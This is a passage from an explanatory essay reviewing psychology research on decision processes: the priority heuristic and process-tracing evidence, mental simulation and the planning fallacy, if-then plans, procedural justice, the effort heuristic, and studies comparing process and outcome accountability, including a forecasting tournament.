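In the choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, the minimums are 3,000 and nothing. They differ by far more than a tenth of 4,000, so a person following these steps stops there and takes the sure money. In the second pair, both minimums are nothing. The chances of getting nothing, 80% and 75%, are too close to settle the choice, so the person takes the gamble with the 4,000 prize. Most people make both of these choices, and the heuristic reproduces them without any multiplication.

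Brandstätter and his colleagues tested the heuristic on 260 problems that other researchers had designed, and it predicted the majority's choice in 87% of them. Three more elaborate theories, using settings estimated from other sets of problems, predicted 79%, 77% and 69%. The heuristic does badly when one gamble is obviously better. For example, it predicts that people will choose an 86% chance of 19 over a 74% chance of 88, but most people sensibly choose the second. Brandstätter and colleagues say that it applies only to difficult choices, where the expected values are close.

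They also ran a small test of the process. If people stop as soon as they find a good enough reason, choices that need all three steps should take longer than choices that need one. Among 121 students, the three-step choices did take slightly longer. For gambles with two possible prizes, the median time was 10.1 seconds, compared with 9.3 for one-step choices.

Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, complained that decision researchers had mostly tested models by how well they fit people's choices. They gave this heuristic a harder test using Mouselab, a program that hides each prize and each probability behind a box on the screen and records which boxes participants open and in what order. Someone following the heuristic should look from one gamble's minimum to the other's, while someone who multiplies prizes by probabilities should go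 back and forth between a prize and its own probability. Participants often moved between prizes and their probabilities, and Johnson and colleagues concluded that the heuristic fails to account for major features of the data.

The overall results were less one-sided than that conclusion. Of their 28 tests, 11 came out as the heuristic predicts, 3 came out the opposite way and 14 were not significant. In their reply, *Postscript*, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig agreed that the test of moves between prizes and probabilities mattered more than the others, but they disputed how to read it. They reckoned that a person who multiplies makes four such moves for every move across the gambles, a ratio of 4, while a person who follows the heuristic makes two for every four, a ratio of 0.5. If half the participants did each, the average ratio would be 2.25, so a ratio somewhat above 1 would not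 show that most people multiply. The arithmetic is right if one averages the participants' ratios, but adding up everybody's moves first gives six to five, or 1.2, for the same even split, so their defence would cover a much smaller range of ratios above 1.

Three of the heuristic's inventors and defenders later joined a further test and, to their credit, published mixed results. Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, gave 40 students 24 difficult choices in Mouselab and compared the heuristic with a model that weighs and adds everything. The order in which students opened the boxes fit the heuristic better on all nine measures, but how often they opened each box fit the weighing model better overall. Students should also have opened more boxes when the heuristic required more steps, but they opened slightly fewer (11.9 for three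 steps against 13.2 for one).

So the process data count against the priority heuristic as a full account of how people choose, even though it had predicted their choices better than its rivals. The data don't support the rivals either, since *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* reports that people's eye movements fitted neither the heuristic nor prospect theory, one of the most widely used weighing theories. To forecast choices between similar gambles, it is enough to use whichever model forecasts best, but helping people choose better would require knowing how they choose now.

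The evidence also varies with the recording method. In their reply, Brandstätter and colleagues note that people comparing gambles aloud show the most evidence of considering one reason at a time, people using Mouselab show the least, and people whose eye movements are recorded fall in between. Mouselab requires people to open boxes with a mouse, which is slower than glancing and may change how they search.

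### A question of proportion

Some psychologists have studied the methods people use to decide. *Process tracing*, the recording of what people look at, say or do on the way to a decision, is about fifty years old. In 1976 John Payne had people choose between options by opening envelopes that held cards with facts on them, often while thinking aloud. He, James Bettman and Eric Johnson later developed Mouselab, and their book *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993) argued that people switch between strategies to suit the task. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues edited a handbook of process-tracing methods.

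Some findings about how people make decisions could not have come from recording their answers. In studies of active information search, participants get a bare description of a decision and must ask for anything else they want to know. They often don't ask about probabilities, and look instead for ways to control what might go wrong. Most gambling experiments print the odds next to each prize, which gives people information they might never have looked for.

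The complaint is therefore that researchers give process too small a share of their attention, and too little weight when it conflicts with answers. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people's choices fit prospect theory but the thoughts they speak aloud hardly ever do. They suspect that most researchers would keep the theory and dismiss the recordings. They say this would be reasonable if the theory were meant only to predict choices, but not if it were meant to explain how people make them. Johnson (2012) likewise writes in *Choice theories* that modelers have traditionally tried to predict choices from the attributes of the options.

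The people making these judgments know the field well and agree with each other. But Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues support theirs with an imagined experiment and a few examples, not a count of studies. A proper check would take a random sample of articles on bias and record how many collected anything besides answers, and which evidence the researchers believed when the answers conflicted with the rest. Without such figures, the claim that bias research favours answers over methods is a plausible impression, and some of the people who hold it build process-tracing tools.

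## Planning: picturing the goal and neglecting the steps

Much of the research on planning has followed students through exams, essays and theses, because coursework is a convenient setting for studying how people pursue goals. Students already want a good mark, the deadline is usually close, and the researchers don't have to do the marking.

In *Humans are not automatically strategic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Salamon (2010) thinks that most people, most of the time, keep a goal in mind and do something that seems connected with it, without asking whether another route would work better. The essay takes up another writer's example of a man whose only ambition is to be the best comedian ever, and who prepares by watching reruns of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. The cartoon has something to do with comedy, so watching it can feel like progress.

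### Picturing the grade or the studying

Some self-help books recommend picturing a goal as a way to reach it. *Envisioning the Future and Self-Regulation* (Taylor, 2014) quotes one that tells readers to see themselves popular, relaxed and driving a new car. Shelley Taylor, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, doubted that this would help. She and her colleagues compared *outcome simulation*, which is imagining having reached a goal, with *process simulation*, which is imagining the steps towards it.

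In the best-known comparison, published in 1999, Pham and Taylor recruited first-year students a week before a psychology midterm. They told one group to picture themselves reading the chapters and going over their lecture notes. They told another group to picture themselves checking the posted grades, finding the grade they wanted and beaming with joy. Both groups did this for a few minutes a day until the exam, while a control group only kept track of its studying. The night before the exam, the researchers phoned everyone to ask how long they had studied, when they had started and how often they had reviewed each chapter.

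According to Taylor, the students who imagined studying started early, studied for longer and gained several points on the exam. Those who imagined the grade said they were highly motivated, more so than the other groups, but they hardly studied any more than they would have anyway. They scored significantly lower than the students who imagined studying. In a second study, the students who imagined the grade also did significantly worse than the control group.

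The second study included students who imagined both the studying and the grade. They scored more like the students who had imagined only the grade. Taylor had reason to expect the combination to work, since athletes often imagine both the result and the steps towards it. The golfer Jack Nicklaus wrote that before every shot he saw the ball lying where he wanted it, then its path through the air, then the swing that would send it there. The combination may have failed because it was more of a chore, as these students practised their mental exercise less often than the other groups.

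Pham and Taylor found that students who pictured themselves studying planned their time better and felt less anxious, and in a statistical analysis these two changes accounted for their better grades. By the night before the exam, students who had pictured the grade instead were hoping for a full letter grade lower than they had at first.

This account is plausible, but the analysis can't establish it. The experimenters controlled what each student imagined, but not how calm she was or how well she planned, and a student may feel calm because she has already done the work. The students also reported their own hours of study, just after a week of hearing how important it was to see themselves studying.

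*Synthesizing the effects of mental simulation on behavior change*, a meta-analysis, notes that the gain in grades from imagining the steps, compared with the control group, was not statistically significant. The difference between imagining the steps and imagining the grade is better supported, but part of it may have arisen because imagining the grade did harm.

### Online courses and pooled results

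In *Mental Simulation Effects on Performance*, Al Ghazo, Daqqa and colleagues (2020) tried a similar exercise with 269 women taking online summer courses at a university in Saudi Arabia. At the start of term, and again before the midterm, each student wrote down five actions. Half listed things they would do to get a high mark, and half listed things they would do after learning they had got one. The researchers compared the women's marks with those of 269 students who had taken the same courses from the same instructors in an earlier semester. The table gives average marks out of 100.

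| | Imagined the steps | Imagined the high mark | Earlier students |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early assignments** | 85.0 | 89.8 | 84.5 |
| **Midterm exam** | 84.6 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| **Later assignments** | 90.2 | 86.0 | 86.3 |

Midterm marks did not differ reliably between the two groups. Students who imagined the high mark did better on the early assignments, while those who imagined the steps did better on the later ones. Averaged over both sets, their scores were nearly equal, at 87.6 for the steps and 87.9 for the mark.

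Al Ghazo and colleagues suggest that a pleasant picture of success helps students get started, and that knowing the steps becomes more useful as they gain experience of the course. They had not predicted this pattern, so their explanation needs to be tested on new students. The earlier students are also a poor control group. The researchers chose them partly because their final grades were close to those of the women in the study, so overall grades would look similar whether or not the exercises helped.

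The students also predicted their midterm marks, and both groups overestimated by about six points. Those who had imagined the steps were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate.

The meta-analysis pooled 94 studies, with 123 comparisons between people who imagined a future act or event and people who did not. Imagining helped by about half a standard deviation on average. But many of the studies had people mentally rehearse a physical skill, such as a golf putt or a sequence of piano notes, which is different from picturing a week of revision. Imagining a good outcome had a smaller but reliable benefit of 0.23 standard deviations, which is evidence against a general rule that picturing success is harmful.

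Only five comparisons tested process simulation by itself, and the article reports them inconsistently. Its results section lists process simulation among the types that reliably helped, but its discussion describes the effect as small and not statistically significant. The effect may be understated, because the analysis counted non-significant results as zero when the original article gave no usable figures, and Pham and Taylor's exam result was one of these. Even so, five comparisons can't show that imagining the steps is generally better than imagining the goal, and the analysis found no significant differences between the types of imagining. Taylor's own results also vary. In her essay-writing study with Pham, which Al Ghazo and colleagues summarise, both exercises improved the essays.

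### Why projects run late

Taylor and her colleagues also asked students to choose a piece of coursework due in the following week, such as a lab report, and say when they would start and finish it. Overall, only 30% finished when they had said they would. The figure was 14% among students who only monitored their progress each day, 33% among those who imagined handing in the finished project with confidence, and 41% among those who imagined gathering their materials and getting down to work. Students who imagined doing the work also found it easier than the others did. However, any daily exercise may have helped by reminding students about the work, and nobody checked the quality of what they produced.

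Even in the best group, most students finished later than they had predicted. The *planning fallacy*, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. The Sydney Opera House is a well-known example. Its planners expected to finish it early in 1963 for $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 at a cost of $102 million.

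A government may deliberately understate the cost of an opera house to win approval for it. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, therefore studied ordinary tasks where people have little reason to deceive anyone. They phoned 37 psychology students finishing their undergraduate theses and asked when they would submit them. They also asked for one date if everything went as well as it possibly could and another if everything went as badly as it could.

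| | Average days from the phone call |
|---|---|
| **If everything went well** | 27.4 |
| **Best guess** | 33.9 |
| **If everything went badly** | 48.6 |
| **Actual time** | 55.5 |

Only 30% of the students finished by their best-guess date, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date. The true delay was longer than the table shows, because the average leaves out four students who still hadn't submitted when the researchers stopped checking two semesters later.

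The forecasts still had some value, because students who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77). A supervisor who added three weeks to each student's best guess would have been about right on average.

In a later study, Buehler and colleagues had people think aloud while predicting how long their work would take. They mostly described how the work would go, and made little use of how long similar work had taken them before. This makes the planning fallacy an awkward example of people caring too much about results. They were already thinking about the steps, and would have made better forecasts by paying more attention to the results of their earlier work.

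Kahneman and Tversky distinguished between singular and distributional information. Singular information is about the task at hand, such as which chapters are still to write. Distributional information is about how long similar tasks have taken the same person or others. Buehler and colleagues give three reasons why people underuse distributional information: making a prediction directs attention towards the future, it can be hard to say which past tasks are similar enough to count, and people explain away their earlier failures. For example, an academic who brought work home last weekend and didn't touch it may blame a visit from his in-laws, then bring work home again this weekend because they aren't coming.

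If this explanation is right, making people use their past experience should improve their forecasts. It did in the fourth study, where people told to connect their past experience with the present task no longer underestimated how long it would take. Observers predicting somebody else's progress also made more use of that person's record, but they overestimated how long the work would take.

*Planning Fallacy*, an essay on the same subject, recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring everything special about this one. It warns that the answer will sound "hideously long" but will be true. This works only when similar projects exist. A household fitting its first kitchen can ask the neighbours how long theirs took, but the architects of the opera house had few comparable buildings to ask about.

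### When a detailed plan makes the forecast worse

Adding detail to a plan often doesn't make its forecast more realistic, because a plan usually describes what will happen if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a new kitchen takes ten jobs, one after another. Each job normally takes two days, but one time in five a part is missing or the plumber is ill, and it takes seven. A careful planner who writes down the normal time for every job will predict 20 days. But the average job takes 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3 days, so she should expect the kitchen to take 30. If delays are independent, the chance that all ten jobs go normally and the kitchen is finished in 20 days is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

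She could list 50 jobs without getting closer to the truth. She may even become more confident, like the students who imagined the steps and then trusted their inflated predictions more. Buehler and Griffin reported in 2003 that people who had planned their Christmas shopping in detail predicted earlier finishing dates than other people did, but did not finish correspondingly earlier.

Listing the parts of a task can help people forecast how long it will take when it reminds them of work they had forgotten. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found in 2004 that people gave longer estimates after breaking a task into its components. *Backward planning* tested another method, working back from the finished task, and found that people who did this predicted later completion than people who planned forwards. They also seemed to think more about interruptions and obstacles. So listing steps helps a forecast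 if it brings up things that take time, but hurts it if people imagine each step leading promptly to the next.

Plans are still useful for getting work done. In a kitchen renovation, a plan can help ensure that somebody orders the tiles before the tiler arrives, and Taylor's students who imagined the steps were more likely to finish on time. But to predict when the work will be done, the same person may need to ignore the steps. Buehler's students would have predicted better by looking at their past work.

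### Goals that are far away

People may neglect the steps more when a goal is further off. In *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations*, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope (1998) argued that decisions about the distant future depend more on desirability, how much someone values the result of an action, while decisions about the near future depend more on feasibility, how easy the action is to carry out. For example, someone who agrees in March to give a lecture in November might think about why the lecture is worth giving, then turn to slides, trains and childcare in the last week of October.

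The idea would explain why people so often take on commitments they later regret. It belongs to a larger theory that distance makes people think more abstractly. Psychologists have since disagreed about how reliable that theory's effects are, so it is safer to treat the idea as a hypothesis than as an established fact.

The pattern, if it is real, is partly sensible. In March, the lecturer doesn't know what her week in November will look like, but she already knows whether she cares about the subject. She makes a mistake only if she assumes there will be no obstacles because she doesn't know of any yet. She could avoid this by remembering that her past Novembers were at least as busy as her Octobers.

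### If-then plans

A person can know every step and still not take the first one. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed a simple remedy, which he called an *implementation intention* and others often call an *if-then plan*. The person chooses in advance what to do in a particular situation. A woman who wants to learn Spanish might decide, "If I sit down on the 8.15 train, I will open my vocabulary list." She then doesn't have to decide each morning when and where to begin.

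*From conscious thought to automatic action* (Martiny-Huenger, 2017) gives one account of how such a plan could work. On this view, understanding words about a situation partly reactivates the experience of seeing it and acting in it. When the woman rehearses the sentence about the train, she links the sight of her seat to the movement of getting out her list. Seeing the seat can later set off the action without further deliberation.

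In 2006, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 94 tests and found that forming if-then plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. *The when and how of planning* (2024), a meta-analysis by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer, covers 642 tests and reports average effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the type of outcome. The plans worked better when people were highly motivated, when they used the if-then form, and when they rehearsed the plan. Gollwitzer invented the technique and so had a stake in the result, but few methods for changing behaviour have been tested so often.

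The technique can fail. *Theory-Based Interventions Combining Mental Simulation and Planning Techniques to Improve Physical Activity* describes two randomised trials that added if-then plans to an imagining exercise, and neither had an effect. Participants imagined the process in one trial and the outcome in the other. One possible explanation in the article is that picturing an ideal result distracted people from the cue that should have set off the action, but this would account only for the trial in which they imagined the outcome.

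Research on if-then plans provides the best evidence that attending to a step helps people reach their goals. But the step is small, and making the plan doesn't show whether it is the right step. The aspiring comedian could make an excellent if-then plan to put on *Garfield* at eight every evening, and follow it without getting better at comedy.

### Pleasant fantasies

Students who imagined their good grade felt motivated but worked no harder, and Taylor compares them with the daydreamers in Gabriele Oettingen's research. Oettingen (2012) separates expectations from fantasies. An expectation is a judgment about how likely something is, while a fantasy is a freely imagined picture of it that may have nothing to do with its likelihood. For example, a graduate may daydream about a job she has no hope of getting and never about the one she confidently expects.

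Positive expectations and positive fantasies predict different results. In a study by Oettingen and Thomas Wadden of women in a weight-loss programme, those who expected to succeed lost more weight, but those with the most positive fantasies about being slim lost less. Oettingen and Doris Mayer later found a similar pattern among graduates looking for work, with positive expectations linked to more success and positive fantasies to less.

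Oettingen's explanation is that a person who imagines success has already enjoyed some of the reward, so she feels less need to work for it. This fits the students in front of the glass case quite well. But the studies of dieters and graduates only measured people's fantasies, and a job search that is going badly may itself lead someone to daydream more. The meta-analysis also found that imagining a good outcome helped a little on average. Whether imagining success does harm may depend on what the person does afterward.

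Oettingen developed an exercise called *mental contrasting*, in which a person first imagines the future she wants and then the obstacle to it in her present life. Someone who hopes to pass an exam might imagine the good grade and then the friends who come round every evening. Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001) found that people who did this became more committed to the goal if they expected to succeed and less committed if they didn't. People who imagined only the good future, or only the obstacles, were about equally committed whether or not they expected to succeed.

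The students in Pham and Taylor's combined group also imagined both a good grade and the work it would take, but nobody asked them to think about what might stop them. That may be why the combination failed, though no experiment has compared the two exercises on the same exam. But in the meta-analysis, people who only imagined a poor performance or a bad outcome did no better than people who imagined nothing.

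### Are people strategic?

Salamon lists eight things that she says people don't do automatically. They don't:

- ask what they are trying to achieve
- ask how they could tell whether they had achieved it, and track their progress
- become curious about information that would help
- gather that information, for instance by noting which methods have worked for them before
- test many different methods
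- put most of their remaining effort into the methods that work best
- check that they really want the goal
- use their surroundings and the people around them to keep themselves going

She compares people's failure to do these things with an eight-year-old failing a calculus test. The child fails because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides him to the right ones, not because he is afraid of success.

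The evidence is strongest for her claim about gathering information. Buehler's students had the most useful information in their own memories, but they didn't use it in their forecasts until somebody made them. The claim about surroundings has indirect support. Telling people to make if-then plans, which tie an action to a cue, helps them, and it wouldn't if everybody already planned this way. Mental contrasting gives the same kind of support to the claim about checking the goal. Oettingen and colleagues note that most theories of how people pursue goals assume that the goal is already set, so psychologists have often skipped this question too.

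The coaches who changed their line-ups after unlucky losses and the doctors who switched delivery methods after a complication lend some support to her claims about testing methods. They tried something different, but they were responding to the latest result and didn't weigh it against their whole record.

Tracking progress works less well. Taylor's control group did that every day for a week, and only 14% finished on time. The study had no group that did nothing, so tracking may still have helped a little, but it was not enough.

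The planning studies don't test her other two claims, because students given an exam to prepare for were told what they were trying to achieve, and none of the studies measured curiosity.

The evidence for her explanation is weaker still. She writes that humans are only just capable of general intelligence, and that perhaps 5% of people could see the use of these habits once somebody pointed them out, but she offers no data for that figure. The success of if-then plans among ordinary students and patients suggests that understanding isn't the main obstacle. She is more convincing when she says that the part of the mind that reasons in words doesn't control the motives that drive behaviour. Her example is someone who knows that a glass floor is safe but is afraid to step on it.

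Being unsystematic can also be reasonable. Salamon asks why people who type for hours every day still use two fingers. If learning to touch-type takes 20 hours of practice and saves ten minutes a day, they would recover the time in 120 working days, so she is probably right about them. But the course would not be worth taking for somebody who types one letter a week. Comparing options also takes time, and considering every possible way to spend a Saturday would take most of the day. Her claim that people use routes "far less effective" than those they could find is about instrumental rationality. To test it, a researcher would have to subtract the time and effort of finding the better route, which none of the planning studies did.

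One of her readers complained that most comments under the essay debated how intelligent people are, and very few proposed anything to try.

### Working for the points

People can also become so attached to a step that they forget what it was for. In *Medium Maximization*, Christopher Hsee and colleagues (2003) offered participants a choice between a short task that earned 60 points and a slightly longer one that earned 100. The points could only be exchanged for ice cream, with vanilla for 60 points and pistachio for 100.

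Most participants preferred vanilla. When the experimenters offered vanilla for the short task and pistachio for the long one, without points, most people chose the short task. When the experimenters added points, many more chose the long task. They did extra work to earn more points, then exchanged them for a flavour that most of them liked less.

Hsee and his colleagues call something like points a *medium*, because people want it only for what it brings them. Money, air miles and exam marks can also be media. Trying to get more of a medium is usually a good rule, because people with more money can normally buy everything that people with less can, and have some left over. The rule failed in the experiment because the larger number of points led to a worse reward. The participants knew this from the start, so missing information doesn't explain their choices.

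Unlike the students who pictured their grades and did too little work, Hsee's participants did the work without thinking enough about the reward. Imagining the taste of the ice cream for a few seconds might have helped them more than any plan.

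## When people do weigh process, and what accountability for process achieves

In most of the studies so far, people gave process too little weight or couldn't see it, but sometimes people do care about it. Someone who loses a court case usually wants to know whether the judge listened to her, and someone who misses a promotion wants to know whether the boss read her file or just gave the job to a friend.

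### Losing fairly

*Procedural justice* is the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the decision itself. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker studied it in the 1970s with simulated legal disputes. Disputants were more satisfied, and thought the procedure fairer, when they could present their own case, even though someone else gave the verdict. Thibaut and Walker attributed this to self-interest, arguing that people want a say because they expect it to get them a better result. If that is the whole explanation, people care about the procedure only because they care about the outcome.

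A 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley suggests that people value having a say even when it can't change the result. The experimenter set students a work target and let some give their opinion beforehand, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke afterwards, too late to change the target, thought the procedure fairer than students who never spoke did, but less fair than those who spoke beforehand did. Lind and Tom Tyler had argued that people treat a procedure as a sign of how their group regards them. On this view, a judge who listens to a litigant shows her that she matters, whatever he then decides.

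Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed research on fair procedures in 1996 and found that a fair procedure matters most when the outcome is unfavourable. *High procedural fairness*, a later article by Brockner and others, says the pattern has appeared in more than 40 other studies. For example, a fair process for deciding pay would affect employees' support for their employer more when the decision goes against them than when it goes their way.

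| | Got the rise | Didn't get it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair procedure** | 8 | 7 |
| **Unfair procedure** | 7 | 3 |

A fair procedure adds only one point of support for the employer among people who got the rise, but four among people who didn't. Missing the rise reduces support by one point if the procedure was fair and by four if it was unfair. A firm that has to disappoint its staff therefore has good reason to explain its decision and listen to them.

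The top left and bottom left cells are nearly equal, though, so people who got what they wanted hardly cared how they got it. The drunk driver's friends reacted in much the same way when he got home. If people care about procedure mainly after bad news, they won't catch bad procedures that happen to give them results they like.

People give more weight to process when they evaluate themselves. A runner who loses a rigged race can blame the rigging and think as well of herself as before. Losing a fair race affects her opinion of herself more because she doesn't have that excuse.

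Researchers disagree about how much procedure matters compared with outcomes. *Justice Sotomayor and the Jurisprudence of Procedural Justice*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, says that people's views of a judge's decision depend more on whether they think the procedure was fair than on who won. *Procedural Fairness Overrated* argues that outcomes overwhelmingly determine whether people accept government policies, and that procedures have little effect. *How Litigants in Dutch Courtrooms Come to Trust Judges* (2024) argues that the link between fair procedure and trust in judges depends on context, including how concerned litigants are about the outcome.

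Part of the disagreement may come from asking different questions. A citizen can believe parliament debated a new tax fairly, trust parliament more for it, and still find the tax unacceptable.

This research counts against the claim that people ignore process in general, but it shows little about whether they can recognise good reasoning. Litigants can see whether a judge lets them speak and treats both sides alike, but not how the judge weighs the evidence. They might well be satisfied with a judge who heard everybody patiently and then decided the case for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

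### Eighteen hours on a poem

People also use process to judge a product. In 2004, Justin Kruger and three colleagues proposed the *effort heuristic*, a tendency to rate a work more highly when it seems to have taken more effort. In one experiment, people read a poem and were told that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Those told 18 hours rated the poem higher. In another, people compared two paintings, one supposedly made in 4 hours and the other in 26. The experimenters swapped the figures for half of the participants, and people tended to prefer whichever painting was said to have taken longer.

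FORRT's *The effort heuristic* classifies the replication record as mixed, based on one article. That article, *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (Ziano, Yeung and colleagues, 2023), repeated the painting and poem experiments online. The painting result replicated, but the poem result did not. A revised version of the poem experiment with new participants gave mixed results.

One possible reason is that people who compare two paintings see how long each one took, while somebody who reads that a poem took 18 hours may not know whether that is long for a poem. But seeing both times also makes it easier to guess what the experimenters expect, so the result that held up comes from the design in which people could more easily have given the answers they thought were wanted.

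Judging a painting by the hours spent on it is the reverse of judging a decision by its outcome. Both can be sensible when people have little else to go on, as may be true of someone who can't tell a good abstract painting from a bad one. But hours are a crude measure of process, since the poet who took 18 hours may have spent 14 of them stuck on the last line.

### Answering for how one decides

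When an employer judges her staff by how they make decisions, whether their decisions improve is a separate question from whether she judges them fairly. *Process accountability* means having to justify how one made a decision, and *outcome accountability* means having to answer for its results. Most laboratory studies of judgment involve neither. In the dissertation *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga repeats the psychologist Philip Tetlock's complaint that such studies take place in a "social vacuum", where participants don't have to explain themselves to anyone.

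Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, argue that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect or make matters worse, depending on the circumstances.

Most early experiments favoured process accountability over outcome accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews findings that process accountability made people search for information more thoroughly and made them less likely to keep funding a failing project just because they had already spent so much on it. The usual explanation is that having to answer for results makes people anxious, which makes their thinking rigid, while people who must answer for their methods can relax a little because a defensible method will protect them even if they are unlucky.

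In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates tested how accountability affected people's judgments about others' attitudes. They measured two aspects of accuracy. A person has good *calibration* if about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely turn out to be true. She has good *discrimination* if she gives higher probabilities to things that are true than to things that aren't. A forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance before every toss of a fair coin has excellent calibration but no discrimination.

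In Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's first experiment, process accountability improved calibration, and in their second it improved discrimination, but overall accuracy did not improve in either. Process accountability also led people to use irrelevant information more often, perhaps because someone who expects to defend her method feels safer saying that she considered everything. The researchers compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, who already wants to hit the ball and learns nothing about how to do it.

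### Taxi fares and tomato plants

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) challenged the idea that process accountability is always better than outcome accountability. In three studies, people learned to make predictions from several cues. Process accountability consistently led to better judgments when each cue simply added to the answer, but it had no such advantage when the cues interacted.

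Estimating a taxi fare is an example of an additive task. Suppose a taxi charges £3 to start, £2 a mile and £1 for each suitcase. A passenger who doesn't know the prices but has seen enough fares can work out what each mile and each suitcase adds. She can then estimate the fare for a four-mile trip with two suitcases as £3 + £8 + £2 = £13. If she has to explain her estimates, she has a reason to work out these prices and apply them consistently.

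The growth of tomato plants is different, because light and water interact. Suppose a plant with both grows 10 cm in a week, and a plant that lacks either doesn't grow at all. Asking how much water adds has no single answer, because it adds 10 cm in the light and nothing in the dark. If all four combinations are equally common, a gardener who insists on a fixed value for each cue can do no better than

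growth = −2.5 + 5 × light + 5 × water

where each cue is 1 if the plant has it and 0 if it doesn't. This rule is wrong by 2.5 cm for every plant.

With only two cues, she could easily state the right rule instead. With four cues, each at several levels, she may do better to remember individual plants and predict that a new one will grow like the ones it most resembles. De Langhe and colleagues concluded that process accountability improves people's use of rules about separate cues but does not change how they judge from remembered examples. (Patil and colleagues describe the result more strongly, saying that outcome accountability *improved* performance on the interacting tasks. De Langhe and colleagues, in their own summary, claim only that the advantage of process accountability did not extend to them.)

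Researchers in Germany and Switzerland examined these strategies more closely in a 2017 paper. Participants estimated how toxic cartoon bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. They judged 25 bugs ten times each and were told the right answer each time. In 20 of these 250 trials, participants in one group had to explain their judgment well enough for someone else to reproduce it. The better that person did, the better the participant's chance of winning a €50 voucher.

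In the first experiment, with 144 participants, the features' effects multiplied, as those of light and water do. The researchers expected explaining to push people towards rules and make them less accurate, but it did neither. In the second experiment, with 110 participants, the features' effects added up, so explaining should have helped, but again it changed neither people's strategies nor their accuracy. In the final test, the results were about eleven times more probable if explaining made no difference than if it helped.

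Participants were slightly less confident just after explaining a judgment, so being asked to explain made them think. But people who gave better explanations weren't reliably more accurate. That would make sense if they couldn't observe how they were judging, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect.

De Langhe and colleagues compared process accountability with outcome accountability, whereas these experiments compared it with no demand for an explanation. Process accountability might have looked good in the earlier studies only because outcome accountability did harm. The researchers suggest this, but it doesn't fit their own design very well. They paid everybody for accuracy on every bug, so their comparison group already had a mild form of outcome accountability, and it did just as well as the process group. The harm may come from expecting to face a critical audience, which a small cash bonus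 doesn't involve.

### Ten months of forecasts

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, gave people months to learn, compared with an hour in the cartoon-bug experiment. Their experiment was part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people, working alone or in teams, could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could update their forecasts and write notes explaining them.

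All the forecasters first took a 90-minute course on forecasting, which taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened before. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. Outcome forecasters were accountable only for their accuracy and could ignore the course. Process forecasters were accountable only for the quality of their forecasting process. Hybrid forecasters were accountable equally for both.

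Half of the process score was based on behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful each note was and how well it applied what the course taught.

Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, which for a question with two possible answers is

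(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave an answer, and o is 1 if that answer turned out right and 0 if it didn't. Somebody who gives 75% to the right answer scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 2, and saying 50% to everything earns 0.5.

The table shows the Brier score for each condition's average forecast and how often people changed their own forecasts after reading a note from that condition.

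| Accountable for | Brier score (lower is better) | Readers who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| **Both** | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| **Process** | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The outcome forecasters were the most accurate. They scored about the same as someone who always gave 63% to the right answer, while the process forecasters scored about the same as someone who always gave 59%. The gap between the two groups grew over the season. It was smaller when Chang and colleagues scored people individually. On that measure, the two groups did about equally well on early questions, and the outcome forecasters did better on later ones. The hybrid forecasters kept up with the outcome forecasters throughout.

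Process forecasters were better at helping others. Their notes were more likely to change a reader's mind, and across all conditions, 85% of such changes made the reader more accurate. An organisation that wants its staff to learn from each other could reasonably accept slightly worse forecasts in return.

Rewarding good practice didn't produce the best forecasts, which is odd because people who said they used the course's methods were more accurate in every condition. Perhaps keen forecasters both use the methods and forecast well, and rewarding the methods makes people use them without making them keen. Developers who train AI systems on their steps face a similar risk. The forecasters are less likely to have gamed the score deliberately, because they knew roughly how Chang and colleagues calculated it but not which behaviours counted.

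Feedback is another possible explanation. Outcome forecasters received an accuracy score each time one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Process forecasters learned what had happened but didn't get a detailed breakdown of their accuracy until the season ended. They could have worked out their own accuracy sooner, but probably few did. So the experiment shows that outcome accountability with regular scores beat process accountability without them, and the scores may explain much of the difference. Among people working alone, 78% of process forecasters stayed to the end, compared with 86% of outcome forecasters.

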